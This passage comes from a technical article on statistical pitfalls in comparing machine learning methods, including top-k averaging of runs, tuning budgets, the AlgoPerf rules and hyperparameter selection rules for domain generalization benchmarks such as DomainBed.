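| Median | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Top 3 of 10, expected | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
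| Failure rate | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Mean of successful runs | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The median and the interquartile mean both rank the method with occasional crashes first, as a defender of top-k averages would want, and the erratic method far behind, but neither shows that the first method fails one time in ten.

The interquartile mean uses the middle half of the scores, while the median depends on only the middle one or two, so the interquartile mean usually varies less between experiments. Agarwal and colleagues studied both as summaries across 26 Atari games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median differed by 0.05 between experiments with 3 and 100 runs per game, while the interquartile mean differed by only 0.006. However, they pooled the runs from all games before trimming, so trimming can discard every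 run from a game on which a method always fails.

Trimming doesn't help in Kumar and Nagaraj's simulation, because half the runs fail and removing the lowest quarter leaves many of those failures in. With all 200 runs pooled, the interquartile mean ranks B above A about 70% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary mean.

Reporting the failure rate separately from the mean of the successful runs works much better. In the simulation without noise, B's successful runs average 1.0 if at least one run succeeds. With ten runs, this happens in 99.9% of environments, while the top-3 average reaches 1.0 in 95%. Readers can also check whether the failure rates are similar. The researcher should define failure before seeing the results, since moving the threshold afterwards is another way to select runs.

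Estimating a failure rate takes many runs. If none of ten runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and if none of five fails, it could be as high as 45%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, accepts a single seed for some measurements that average over many prompts, but not for claims that a method is stable across runs.

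According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), five runs are too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and even 30 can be too few if the scores are heavily skewed. The paper suggests plotting individual runs and reporting tolerance intervals, which are meant to contain a given share of all runs with a given confidence. For example, the range from the lowest to the highest score in 20 independent runs contains at least 80% of the method's possible runs with 93% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution.

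### Comparing whole score distributions

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the full distribution of scores. For every score τ, the curve shows the share of runs that did better:

$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of runs scoring above }\tau}{\text{total number of runs}}.$$

If scores cannot be negative, the area under the curve is the mean. The median is the score at which the curve falls to one half. A group of failed runs appears as an early drop, so the plot shows both how often a method fails and how well it does when it doesn't fail.

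The curves also show when a top-k comparison is safe. If one method's curve is never below the other's, its mean is at least as high, and so is its expected top-k average for every k and every number of runs n, as long as the runs are independent and both methods use the same k and n. In Kumar and Nagaraj's simulation, for example, the three curves are equal up to 0.8 and B's is never below the others after that. The top-k average then favours the same method as the mean but can detect the difference with fewer runs.

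If the curves cross, the winner can depend on k and n. Agarwal and colleagues found that when a benchmark has many tasks, one curve rarely stays above another throughout. On 55 Atari games, IQN seems to do better than Rainbow at scores above twice the human level but worse below it. The curves of the reliable and erratic methods cross at 0.95. The reliable method is the better choice for someone who needs a score of 0.9, but only the erratic one can reach 0.97, and using it requires a way to recognise a successful run.

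## Does an equal tuning budget make the comparison fair?

Giving every method the same number of runs removes one large and avoidable bias, but methods still differ in how much they gain from those runs. Suppose two teams unknowingly test the same method under different names. Its runs average 70% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each team reports the average of its top 3 runs by test score. One team makes 20 runs and the other makes 60. If the scores are normally distributed, the selection intensity, which is the expected number of standard deviations by which the top-3 average exceeds the mean, is 1.47 for 20 runs and 1.99 for 60. The teams can therefore expect to report 75.9% and 78.0%, and the team with 60 runs will report the higher score about 85% of the time.

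The gap is smaller if scores have a ceiling. It falls from 2.1 points to 0.9 if they are spread evenly up to that ceiling with the same standard deviation. The smaller gap is still close to the largest lead over ERM that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for any specialised method.

### A hyperparameter that does nothing

Agarwal and colleagues showed that unequal selection has affected published comparisons in reinforcement learning. They gave DER, SUNRISE's baseline, a dummy hyperparameter with eight settings, so choosing the best setting meant picking the luckiest of eight identical three-run experiments.

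If individual runs on a game have standard deviation s, the average of three runs has standard deviation s/√3, and the best of eight such averages is expected to exceed the true mean by 1.42 × s/√3 = 0.82s. If s is 30% of the mean score, the dummy hyperparameter adds about 25% to the expected score.

Choosing a configuration separately for each game makes the bias much worse. If the researcher had to use one configuration on all 26 games, lucky and unlucky scores would partly cancel. With equal spreads on every game, the bias in the average score would fall from 0.82s to 0.16s. The same problem occurs in robustness benchmarks when researchers choose a separate configuration for each test domain.

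CURL's published score was the highest of ten evaluations during training. This extra selection happened within each run, so counting runs would not have revealed it. If an agent's skill stays constant and the evaluation noise is independent and normally distributed, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations of that noise above the agent's true level. Real agents also get better and worse during training, which raises the maximum further.

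CURL's published median score across games was higher than DER's. But when Agarwal and colleagues evaluated both at the end of training, DER's expected median was about 0.18 to 0.20 and CURL's was about 0.10 to 0.11, on a scale where an average human scores 1. A tuning budget therefore has to cover evaluations as well as runs, since twenty runs with ten eligible checkpoints each give 200 candidates to choose from.

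### The expected best score at each budget

*Show Your Work* proposes reporting the expected best score for every budget up to the number of runs actually made. This curve, now usually called a tuning curve, needs no extra training. Suppose a random search has produced B scores, sorted so that v₁ is the lowest and v_B the highest. Imagine drawing n of them at random, with replacement. The best draw is at or below vᵢ with probability (i/B)ⁿ, so it is exactly vᵢ with probability (i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ. The expected best score is then

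$$\hat E_n=\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right].$$

For n = 1 this is the plain mean. In an invented example, a steady method A scores 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, and a variable method B scores 50, 58, 62, 70 and 80. For n = 3 the weights, from lowest score to highest, are 1, 7, 19, 37 and 61, each divided by 125. The weighted averages are 73.2 for A and 72.8 for B.

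*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* proves that this estimate is too low on average for any n above 1. Drawing with replacement can pick the same run twice, so the draws include the top run less often than they should. Drawing without replacement fixes this by averaging the best score over every possible subset of n different runs. The table compares the two estimates.

| Runs allowed | A, with replacement | B, with replacement | A, without | B, without |
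|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 72.8 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 71.2 |
| 3 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 73.5 | 75.2 |
| 4 | 73.4 | 74.8 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| 5 | 73.6 | 76.1 | 74.0 | 80.0 |

Both estimates put A ahead at small budgets and B ahead at large ones, but they disagree about a budget of three.

Curves from real experiments also cross. *Show Your Work* compares logistic regression with a convolutional network at classifying the sentiment of sentences, using 50 random configurations of each. Logistic regression has higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 configurations, after which the network does better. A researcher who tried 5 configurations of each method could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who tried 30 of each. Even when the budgets are equal, a claim that one method is better needs to state the budget.

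The same calculation gives the expected top-k average if we average the best k runs of each subset instead of keeping only the best one. For budgets of 3, 4 and 5 runs, the expected top-3 averages are 72.0, 72.6 and 73.0 for A and 64.0, 68.1 and 70.7 for B. On this measure A scores higher at every budget, because B has only one really good run.

### How certain is a tuning curve?

The bias can change which model appears better when two curves are close. In simulations based on real text classifiers, *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* finds a case where the original estimate, averaged over many sweeps of 25 runs, puts the wrong model ahead at budgets of 20 to 25.

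Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They accepted that the original estimate is biased, but showed that the unbiased one varies more between sweeps. In a simulation with 30-run sweeps, the original had the smaller mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance. They also ran two real classifiers 100 times each and repeatedly drew sweeps of 15 to 30 runs from the results. The unbiased estimate picked the wrong classifier more often than the original did.

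That last test estimated the expected best score for a budget equal to the number of runs in the sweep. At that budget the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed, so the test mostly shows how unreliable a single maximum is. At budgets well below the number of runs, the two estimates are close, and it matters little which one is used.

Sampling variation is the larger problem, as Lourie and colleagues showed with two samples of 25 runs that led to contradictory conclusions. They derive their confidence bands from F(y), the probability that a single run scores at most y. The best of n independent runs scores at most y with probability F(y)ⁿ, so bounds on F give bounds on the whole tuning curve.

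This relation also explains why the bands need so many runs. The median best-of-n score is the score y at which F(y) = 0.5^(1/n). For n = 3, 21% of single runs exceed this score, so it is easy to estimate. For n = 20, only 3.4% do, so a sweep of 20 runs contains fewer than one such run on average.

Lourie and colleagues used the bands to compare two versions of a language model, DeBERTa and DeBERTaV3, with 48 runs each. The 80% bands did not overlap at any budget, which counts as strong evidence for the newer version under their tentative rule of thumb. They call the evidence "fair" if each band excludes the other method's estimated curve, and "weak" if only one band does.

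### What equal n leaves unequal

Methods with more variable runs gain more from every increase in n, even when budgets are equal. In the earlier example, two methods with the same mean but standard deviations of 2 and 6 points differed by 5.9 points in their top-3 averages when each had 20 runs. The expected gap is 2.2 points if each has 5 runs and 8.0 points if each has 60.

The search space can have the opposite effect, because a method with more settings to tune may need more runs to find a good combination. Suppose ERM works well when its learning rate falls in the best third of the search range. A specialised method also needs a penalty weight in the best fifth of its range, so only one configuration in fifteen is good. With 20 random configurations each, ERM has a 98% chance of at least three good runs, and the specialised method has a 15% chance. The specialised method's top-3 average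 will therefore usually include a badly tuned run, even if its good runs are better than ERM's.

Lourie and colleagues' formula for scores near a ceiling, in which γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, gives a more general estimate. If it holds over a whole search space whose worst configuration is 20 points below the ceiling, the best of 20 runs typically falls 0.7 points short of the ceiling with γ = 2 and 3.7 points short with γ = 4. With γ = 4, the best of 60 runs is still typically 2.1 points short. Two methods with the same ceiling can therefore differ by three points with 20 runs each because one is harder to tune.

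Fairness could also mean searching each method's hyperparameters equally finely, but this conflicts with equal n. *Moment Alignment* introduces a method called CMA with two penalty weights, one for differences between domains in the loss gradient and one for differences in the loss curvature. When training only the last layer of a network, the paper tries seven values of each weight, or 49 combinations. A method with one penalty weight, searched equally finely, would get seven configurations. If all configurations were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the expected best score would be 2.2 standard deviations above the mean for 49 configurations and 1.35 for seven.

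The width of each search range matters as much as the number of settings. If good learning rates span a factor of ten, a search on a logarithmic scale over a factor of a thousand hits them a third of the time, and one over a factor of a million hits them a sixth of the time. Lourie and colleagues warn that with a small enough search space, a model will always tune faster. They chose their own ranges from intuition and past experience, arguing that this is closest to how people will tune the models in practice, but gaining that experience also takes effort.

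Default settings can hide earlier tuning in the same way. Lourie and colleagues compared tuning the number of passes over the training data, between one and four, with leaving it at the default of three. After adjusting for compute, they found weak evidence that the default was better, but whoever found that default had already done part of the search. *Show Your Work* estimates such hidden budgets by calculating how much random search would be needed to reproduce a published score. In one case the baselines appeared to have had too little tuning, and in another the estimated unreported computing was about 18 days on a GPU.

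On a robustness benchmark, the search ranges for ERM can be based on years of experience with ordinary training, while a new method's ranges usually come from its inventors. If the inventors narrowed those ranges after seeing test-domain scores, they performed oracle selection before the official sweep began, and giving both methods the same number of runs in that sweep doesn't undo it.

### Five configurations instead of twenty

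*Moment Alignment* also tests CMA on part of DomainBed, using 5 configurations per method instead of the 20 recommended in DomainBed's software. The paper acknowledges that methods may not have reached their full potential, but argues that the limitation "applies equally to all algorithms, ensuring a fair comparison."

The experiment tested four methods on 21 held-out domains from five datasets. With five configurations and three runs of each, this required 1,260 runs and took about ten days on four graphics processors. Twenty configurations would have required 5,040 runs and about forty days.

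The same limit on configurations can lower some methods' scores more than others'. If the best configuration can be identified perfectly, cutting the number tried from 20 to 5 lowers its expected score from 1.87 to 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so each method loses 0.7 of its own standard deviation. That is 0.7 points for a method whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across configurations, and 2.8 points for one with a standard deviation of 4. The cut would change the gap between them by 2.1 points.

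For comparison, these are the average accuracies over the five datasets. Fishr is a related method that matches the variance of gradients across domains.

| Method | Oracle selection | Training-domain validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.2 | 68.1 |
| CORAL | 68.7 | 67.0 |
| Fishr | 71.2 | 68.6 |
| CMA | 71.5 | 68.3 |

CMA, the researchers' own method, has more settings to tune than ERM, so the smaller search probably hurt CMA more. If so, its 2.3-point lead over ERM under oracle selection may be an underestimate. If the ± values printed for each dataset are standard errors, CMA's 0.3-point lead over Fishr has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so it is very weak evidence of which method would do better with 20 configurations.

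The selection score probably mattered more here than the choice of 5 or 20. CMA leads ERM by 2.3 points with oracle selection but by only 0.2 with training-domain validation, which also puts Fishr in first place. Most of the drop comes from a dataset of coloured digits, where CMA's 8.0-point lead over ERM becomes a 0.3-point deficit. A larger search would probably have helped CMA on those digits only if the researchers could recognise its good configurations.

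The small search is adequate for the paper's goal of showing that CMA performs comparably to existing methods of its kind. The researchers call the experiments a proof of concept and say they aren't claiming to surpass other algorithms. But giving each method five configurations doesn't make five enough to rank them. A tuning curve from one to five configurations would be an easy check, because a gap that is still widening at five is unlikely to have reached its final size.

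### Counting compute instead of runs

Runs of different methods can also take very different amounts of time. *Moment Alignment* reports the time per training step on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. ERM took 0.36 seconds, CORAL 0.52, the faster version of CMA 0.73, and Hutchinson, an older method based on random sampling, 7.33. If all train for the same number of steps, 20 ERM runs take about as long as 14 CORAL runs, 10 CMA runs or one Hutchinson run.

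Whether to equalise runs or compute depends on the claim. Equal runs suit claims about what a method can achieve after a comparable search, while equal compute suits a user with a fixed number of machines. The selection intensity for the top 3 is 1.07 with 10 runs and 1.47 with 20, so if equal compute allows 10 runs of CMA and 20 of ERM, a standard deviation of 4 points would give ERM an advantage of 1.6 points. Measured times also depend on the hardware and on how efficient the code is.

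Lourie and colleagues suggest multiplying the number of search rounds by the average compute per run. *Show Your Work* does this for three ways of representing words in a sentiment classifier. Simple word vectors were best for budgets under two hours. Adding the output of a pretrained language model, ELMo, was best between about six hours and a day. Retraining ELMo as well was best with ten days.

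### How AlgoPerf sets the rules

The AlgoPerf competition measures how quickly training algorithms reach a target validation score on several tasks, using the same hardware. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) proposed the competition and warns that a valid entry may require inventors to think more about tuning than they are used to. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report the first results, from 18 entries by 10 teams, in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*.

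Under the external tuning rules, each entry must include its own search space, and the same space applies to every task. The organisers then follow a fixed procedure:

1. Draw five configurations from the search space and train with each.
2. Record the time of the configuration that reaches the target first.
3. Repeat this five times with new seeds.
4. Score the entry by the median of the five recorded times.

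This treats the search as part of the method. The score estimates the typical result of "best of five", which the organisers measure by repeating the whole search, as Agarwal and colleagues say is necessary. A team that submits too wide a range lowers its own score. Teams can still tune privately beforehand, but they must then commit to one search space for all tasks. To discourage overfitting to the known tasks, the organisers also tested entries on modified versions that they withheld until the entries were final.

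Taking the median changed the results on an image classification task. Three entries, including the overall winner and the baseline, reached the target in at least one of the five repeats, but not in the three needed for a valid score. A search that succeeds 40% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five repeats, but only a 32% chance of succeeding at least three times. Scoring the best repeat would have credited these entries with a result that users could not rely on.

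A second set of rules allows no tuning outside the timed run. Entries either use the same settings on every task or tune themselves while the clock is running, with three times the time limit. The winner, based on an algorithm called Schedule Free AdamW, trained 8% faster than the baseline for those rules. It needed no tuning, but on the seven tasks that both completed it was also about 10% faster than the baseline from the external rules, a reasonable method that could try five configurations in parallel. Under the external rules the winner would have ranked eighth, so the ranking depended on how much untimed tuning the rules allowed.

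The external rules required 25 runs per task, or 350 per entry over 14 tasks and task variants, and scoring one entry took about 3,469 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Kasimbeg and colleagues think three repeats would be enough instead of five, which would mean 40% fewer runs. With five repeats of a five-configuration search, a robustness benchmark with four held-out domains would need 100 runs per method, or 400 if each search tried 20 configurations.

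Copying these rules would not address the main difficulty of distribution shift, because AlgoPerf selects and scores runs on the same validation target. Kasimbeg and colleagues state that the competition doesn't capture shift. In a robustness benchmark, the tuning curve should show the expected test score of the run with the best selection score. Sorting the runs by selection score and replacing v₁ to v_B in the formula with their test scores gives this value.

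In the six invented runs from the second section, the benefit of a larger tuning budget depends on how the run is selected. The runs average 47% under the strong shift, which is the expected score with a budget of one run. If a researcher selects the run with the highest strong-shift accuracy (oracle selection), the expected score rises to 56.0% with three runs and 59.7% with six. With training-domain validation, it is 46.9% with three runs and 49.8% with six.

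## Can data from the training domains choose the right runs?

Accuracy on the training domains usually separates a sweep's good runs from its failures, but it ranks the best few poorly. It can also be completely misleading when a feature that helps in the training domains hurts in the test domain. The main evidence comes from DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark for comparing methods under common conditions, and from later studies of how well training-domain scores predict test accuracy.

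### A selection rule as part of the method

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some earlier papers did not explain how they chose hyperparameters. Readers of those papers could not rule out tuning on test data, and they could mistake a difference in tuning for a difference between methods.

As a remedy, they recommend that the inventors of a specialised method supply a selection rule with it. Choosing a penalty weight without test data requires an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. Making good assumptions of this kind is the whole purpose of a specialised method, so they call a method "incomplete" if it leaves the penalty weight open, because it has left out part of the problem it claims to solve.

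DomainBed itself doesn't test methods together with rules of their own. It applies the same three rules to every method, which makes for a controlled comparison but could put a method at a disadvantage if it needs a special rule. The published version covers 14 methods and seven image datasets, and required 58,000 trained models. For each method and test domain, the procedure is:

1. Split the images of every domain into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).
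2. Draw 20 random configurations and train a model with each on the large parts of the training domains.
3. Choose one configuration with the selection rule.
4. Measure the chosen model's accuracy on the large part of the test domain.
5. Repeat everything three times with new configurations, seeds and splits, and report the mean and its standard error.

Repeating the whole search guards against a method winning because its random search got lucky.

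Training-domain validation uses the small part of each training domain and assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that the training and test domains come from one population of domains. With three training domains, it needs three extra models per configuration and then retrains the best configuration on all three domains. Oracle selection uses the small part of the test domain, and DomainBed limits it to the final checkpoint of each run.

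### Fourteen methods under three rules

The table gives average test accuracy over the seven datasets for nine of the 14 methods. SagNet is designed to make the classifier ignore image style, MLDG holds out domains during training to imitate a shift, and MMD matches the distribution of features across domains.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
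| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| SagNet | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| VREx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any of the rules, but in their table CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. The claim holds for training-domain validation, where CORAL leads by 0.9 points, and for oracle selection, where it leads by 0.5. They also report that no improvement over ERM was significant at the 5% level in a t-test, but with three repetitions the test could easily miss a real difference of one point.

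ERM's average varies by 5.5 points across the three columns, which is more than changing the method usually makes a difference. ERM ranks fifth, seventh or joint third among the 14 methods, depending on the selection rule, while CORAL ranks first under every rule.

The gaps are small partly because many of the methods, such as IRM, behave almost like ERM when their penalty weight is close to zero.

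### Coloured digits

The dataset of coloured digits shows how both rules based on training domains can fail. Each image belongs to one of two classes, and the digit's shape predicts the class 75% of the time. Colour predicts it 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another, but the relationship is reversed in the third, so a model that relies on colour scores about 10% there.

When the reversed domain is the test domain, a model that uses only shape can reach 75% on held-out images from the other two domains, while one that uses only colour averages 85%. Training-domain validation will therefore pick a colour model if the sweep contains one, and a larger validation set would only make that choice more certain. Under this rule, ERM scored 10.0% in the reversed domain and IRM scored 10.2%. Under oracle selection, they scored 28.7% and 58.5%. IRM's sweeps contained models that relied much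 less on colour, but training-domain validation did not select them.

Leave-one-domain-out validation has a different problem when the test domain is one of the ordinary domains. The training domains are then the other ordinary domain and the reversed domain. A model that learns to rely on colour in either of them does very badly in the other, while a model that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the method favours configurations that barely train. This is probably why ERM's accuracy in the two ordinary domains was 50.0% and 50.1% with this method, compared with 71.7% and 72.9% under training-domain validation.

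This one artificial dataset accounts for 2.1 of the 3.4 points by which ERM's average is lower under leave-one-domain-out validation than under training-domain validation. Most of the rest comes from TerraIncognita, a dataset of wild animal photographs taken by automatic cameras at four locations.

### More configurations did not help without test data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also reran ERM on PACS with 100 random configurations instead of 20.

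| Selection rule | 20 configurations | 100 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| Oracle | 86.7 | 88.0 |

The larger search produced better models, since oracle selection gained 1.3 points, but training-domain validation gained nothing from them. For normally distributed scores, the expected best of 100 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.87 for the best of 20. If the selection score stayed equally correlated with test accuracy among the highest-scoring runs, the selected run's advantage over a typical run should therefore have grown by about a third. The result suggests that the correlation weakens among those runs, although a change of 0.3 points is within the noise.

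### What DomainBed implies for top-k tables

A DomainBed score and a top-3 average are both means of three test accuracies. In DomainBed, each model is the top-ranked run from a separate search, whereas the models in a top-3 average all come from one search. The standard error beside a DomainBed score therefore describes how much the result varies across repeated searches.

The two numbers also differ in size, so a top-k table and a DomainBed table are not comparable, even for the same method on the same data. Suppose a method's runs average 70% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and training-domain validation has a correlation of 0.3 with test accuracy. By the formulas given earlier, the expected DomainBed score is 70 + 0.3 × 4 × 1.87, or 72.2%, while the top 3 of 20 runs ranked by test accuracy would average 75.9%. The DomainBed protocol also requires 60 runs instead of 20.

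Small leads can be unreliable even then. In the first version of the benchmark, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020 with nine methods, MMD had the highest average under both oracle selection (69.4%) and leave-one-domain-out validation (64.7%). In the published version, it was joint last under oracle selection and next to last under leave-one-domain-out validation. Nearly all of the drop under oracle selection came from DomainNet, the largest dataset, where MMD went from 39.8% to 23.5% with a standard error of 9.4 points. A standard error that large suggests that at least one of the three searches failed. The failure was visible because the results were averaged over whole searches, and a top-3 average from one successful search would not have shown it.

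DomainBed remains a standard test. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* used it in 2026 and still describes existing methods as failing to improve consistently on ERM under a uniform protocol. Its own method, which trains against a range of plausible test distributions, reached 76% on the digits with reversed colours, roughly the most that a model can achieve from shape alone. ERM, IRM, CORAL, Group DRO, VREx and Mixup all scored about 10%. On PACS and on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, the paper describes its results as competitive.

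### Test accuracy that swings during training

Training-domain validation can also fail without a shift as contrived as a reversed colour. In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2022) tracked ERM models through training on TerraIncognita. Validation accuracy at the training locations hardly changed after the early steps, but accuracy at the unseen location kept rising and falling, so validation accuracy couldn't show when to stop training.

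They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the checkpoints in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between validation and test accuracy within a run averaged 0.03 with one camera location as the test domain, and between 0.12 and 0.30 with the other three.

They then averaged the weights. If θₜ is the list of a network's weights after training step t, the averaged network at that step has the weights

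$$\hat\theta_t=\frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\sum_{t'=t_0}^{t}\theta_{t'},$$

where averaging starts at step t₀, which they set to 100. The averaged network changes slowly, because each new step has only a small influence on it. The table shows the range of the rank correlation over the test domains of each dataset. VLCS combines photographs from four collections.

| Dataset | Ordinary weights | Averaged weights |
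|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 0.03 to 0.30 | 0.52 to 0.90 |
| Office-Home | 0.05 to 0.61 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| PACS | 0.09 to 0.31 | −0.38 to 0.62 |
| VLCS | 0.17 to 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.38 |
| DomainNet | 0.65 to 0.96 | 1.00 |

The correlation rose in 19 of the 22 test domains, all except photographs in PACS and two of the collections in VLCS. But a high correlation doesn't always mean that validation helps choose a checkpoint. If both accuracies climb until training ends, the correlation is 1 and the rule amounts to keeping the last checkpoint, which may have happened on DomainNet.

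A top-k average depends on how runs rank against each other. Arpit and colleagues also compared independently trained models at the same training step on PACS and TerraIncognita. Validation accuracy correlated poorly with test accuracy, and the correlation remained poor with weight averaging. Weight averaging can therefore make it easier to pick a checkpoint from one run without making it easier to pick a run from a sweep.

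Weight averaging did improve the models themselves, raising ERM's mean accuracy over the five datasets from 64.0% to 66.5%. Combining the predictions of six weight-averaged networks into one classifier gave 68.0%. Such an ensemble uses all six runs, so nobody has to rank them. Its accuracy is that of a single classifier that a user can deploy, unlike the mean accuracy of the best few runs.

### When better validation accuracy means worse test accuracy

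Across many models, accuracy on the training domains and accuracy on a test domain usually rise together, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". This seems to justify choosing runs by training-domain validation. However, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pattern can hold for a test domain as a whole even when, on a large part of that domain, models with higher training-domain accuracy have lower test accuracy.

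They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with many architectures and hyperparameters, and recorded which test images each model classified correctly. An optimiser then searched for a subset of the test images on which models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. Because an optimiser will find a subset like this by chance, they measured the final correlation on models that were not used in the search.

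On chest X-rays from an unseen hospital system, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of them. For several datasets, the next table gives the largest subset found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Test domain | Images | Largest subset with a reversed trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 |
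| VLCS, one collection | 2,656 | 800 |
| TerraIncognita, one location | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 |

These subsets are not simply the hardest images, because the correlation was close to zero on the images that models misclassified most often. On random subsets, the correlation stayed positive. The X-ray subset also had a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the lung lining (68%, compared with 61% across all images). The evidence for coherent groups is weaker for the other datasets, because most lack this kind of information and automatic descriptions of the selected images were unreliable.

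When the correlation r is negative, the expected gain from selection, r·s·i, becomes a loss. If r is −0.6 and accuracy on such a subset has a standard deviation of 4 points across runs, the top 3 of 20 runs by training-domain validation would average about 3.5 points lower on the subset than randomly chosen runs. Average accuracy over the whole test domain could still improve, but a hospital whose patients mostly resemble the subset would get a worse model.

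The models in this study differ far more than the runs of one sweep, which usually share an architecture and have similar validation accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues found that the reversed trend was weaker when the models used for the search and for the check came from different architecture families, so the size of the correlation in an ordinary sweep could be quite different. Their result mainly shows that a positive trend over a whole test domain does not justify trusting the ranking for every group within it.

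### A rule developed on two datasets and tested on two others

Leave-one-domain-out validation seems closer to the real task than ordinary validation does, so a better version of it might work even though DomainBed's did not. Zaveri tested this idea in stages, without judging any rule on the datasets used to design it.

In a preliminary experiment, Zaveri compared training-domain validation with a score that gave equal weight to a configuration's mean and minimum accuracy over the left-out domains. Each search tried 100 configurations and was repeated ten times on PACS and on a dataset of product reviews. When an adaptive search optimised the score, test accuracy changed by −0.12 points on PACS (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83) and by −0.34 points on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05). The new score required three model fits per configuration instead of one. The adaptive search found configurations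 with higher scores than random search did, so a failure to optimise does not alone explain the disappointing test results.

For the main study, Zaveri fixed a pool of 64 configurations and used it for every task, so that selection rules would choose among the same candidates. The configurations varied six hyperparameters, including two that controlled the learning rates. On VLCS and Office-Home, which provide eight test domains, Zaveri measured the test accuracy of all 64 and used the results to design a rule:

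1. Keep the 16 configurations with the highest training-domain validation accuracy.
2. For each of them, compute the mean accuracy over the left-out training domains and subtract the standard deviation between those domains.
3. Choose the configuration with the highest result.

A configuration that scores 80%, 70% and 60% on three left-out domains has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 8.2. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives 61.8. A configuration that scores 68% on all three domains gets 68.0, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

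Zaveri then froze the rule and tried it on 14 new test domains, four from TerraIncognita and ten from SVIRO, a dataset of computer-generated car interiors. For each domain, Zaveri chose one configuration with the rule and one with plain training-domain validation, then retrained each choice with five seeds.

| Dataset | Frozen rule minus training-domain validation | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
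| TerraIncognita | +0.444 points | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | −0.251 points | 3 | 7 |
| Equal weight to each dataset | +0.097 points | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the combined result runs from −0.685 to +0.960, so the true effect could be a modest benefit or a modest harm. The sign of the result depends on how the domains are weighted, since the unweighted average over the 14 domains is −0.05 points. Changes in individual domains were much larger, ranging from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points for one car model.

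In all 14 domains, the frozen rule chose a configuration with a better leave-one-domain-out score than the one chosen by training-domain validation, but test accuracy improved in only five. Those five were among the eight domains where the rule's choice ranked between second and eighth on training-domain validation. Accuracy fell in the other three, and in all six domains where the choice ranked between ninth and sixteenth. Zaveri noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it is a hypothesis for another experiment to test.

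Variation across seeds makes the comparison even less certain. The frozen rule's lead changed sign across the five seeds in 11 of the 14 domains. A variant of the rule chose differently from training-domain validation in 12 domains, and its lead changed sign in 10 of them. If the sign were random for each seed, it would change with probability 15/16, or in about 13 of 14 domains and 11 of 12, which is only slightly more than observed. A researcher with one seed per configuration could therefore have declared either rule the winner in most of these domains.

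The study trained all the models for only 200 steps, with much of the network frozen. On TerraIncognita, their accuracy averaged over ten animal classes was only between 20% and 31%, while in most of the car interiors their accuracy was above 95%. The rules might rank differently after longer training. Still, a rule that looked good on VLCS and Office-Home gave no clear benefit elsewhere, which shows why rules need to be tested on new datasets.

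### Ranking a whole pool and ranking its top few

Zaveri uses the complete measurements on VLCS and Office-Home to check directly how well each score ranks the 64 configurations. The two measures reported are rank correlation with test accuracy and regret, which is the test accuracy of the best configuration in the pool minus that of the one chosen.

| Selection score | Correlation, VLCS | Correlation, Office-Home | Mean regret |
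|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 points |
| Leave-one-domain-out mean | 0.67 | 0.98 | 2.06 points |
| Leave-one-domain-out mean minus standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.16 points |

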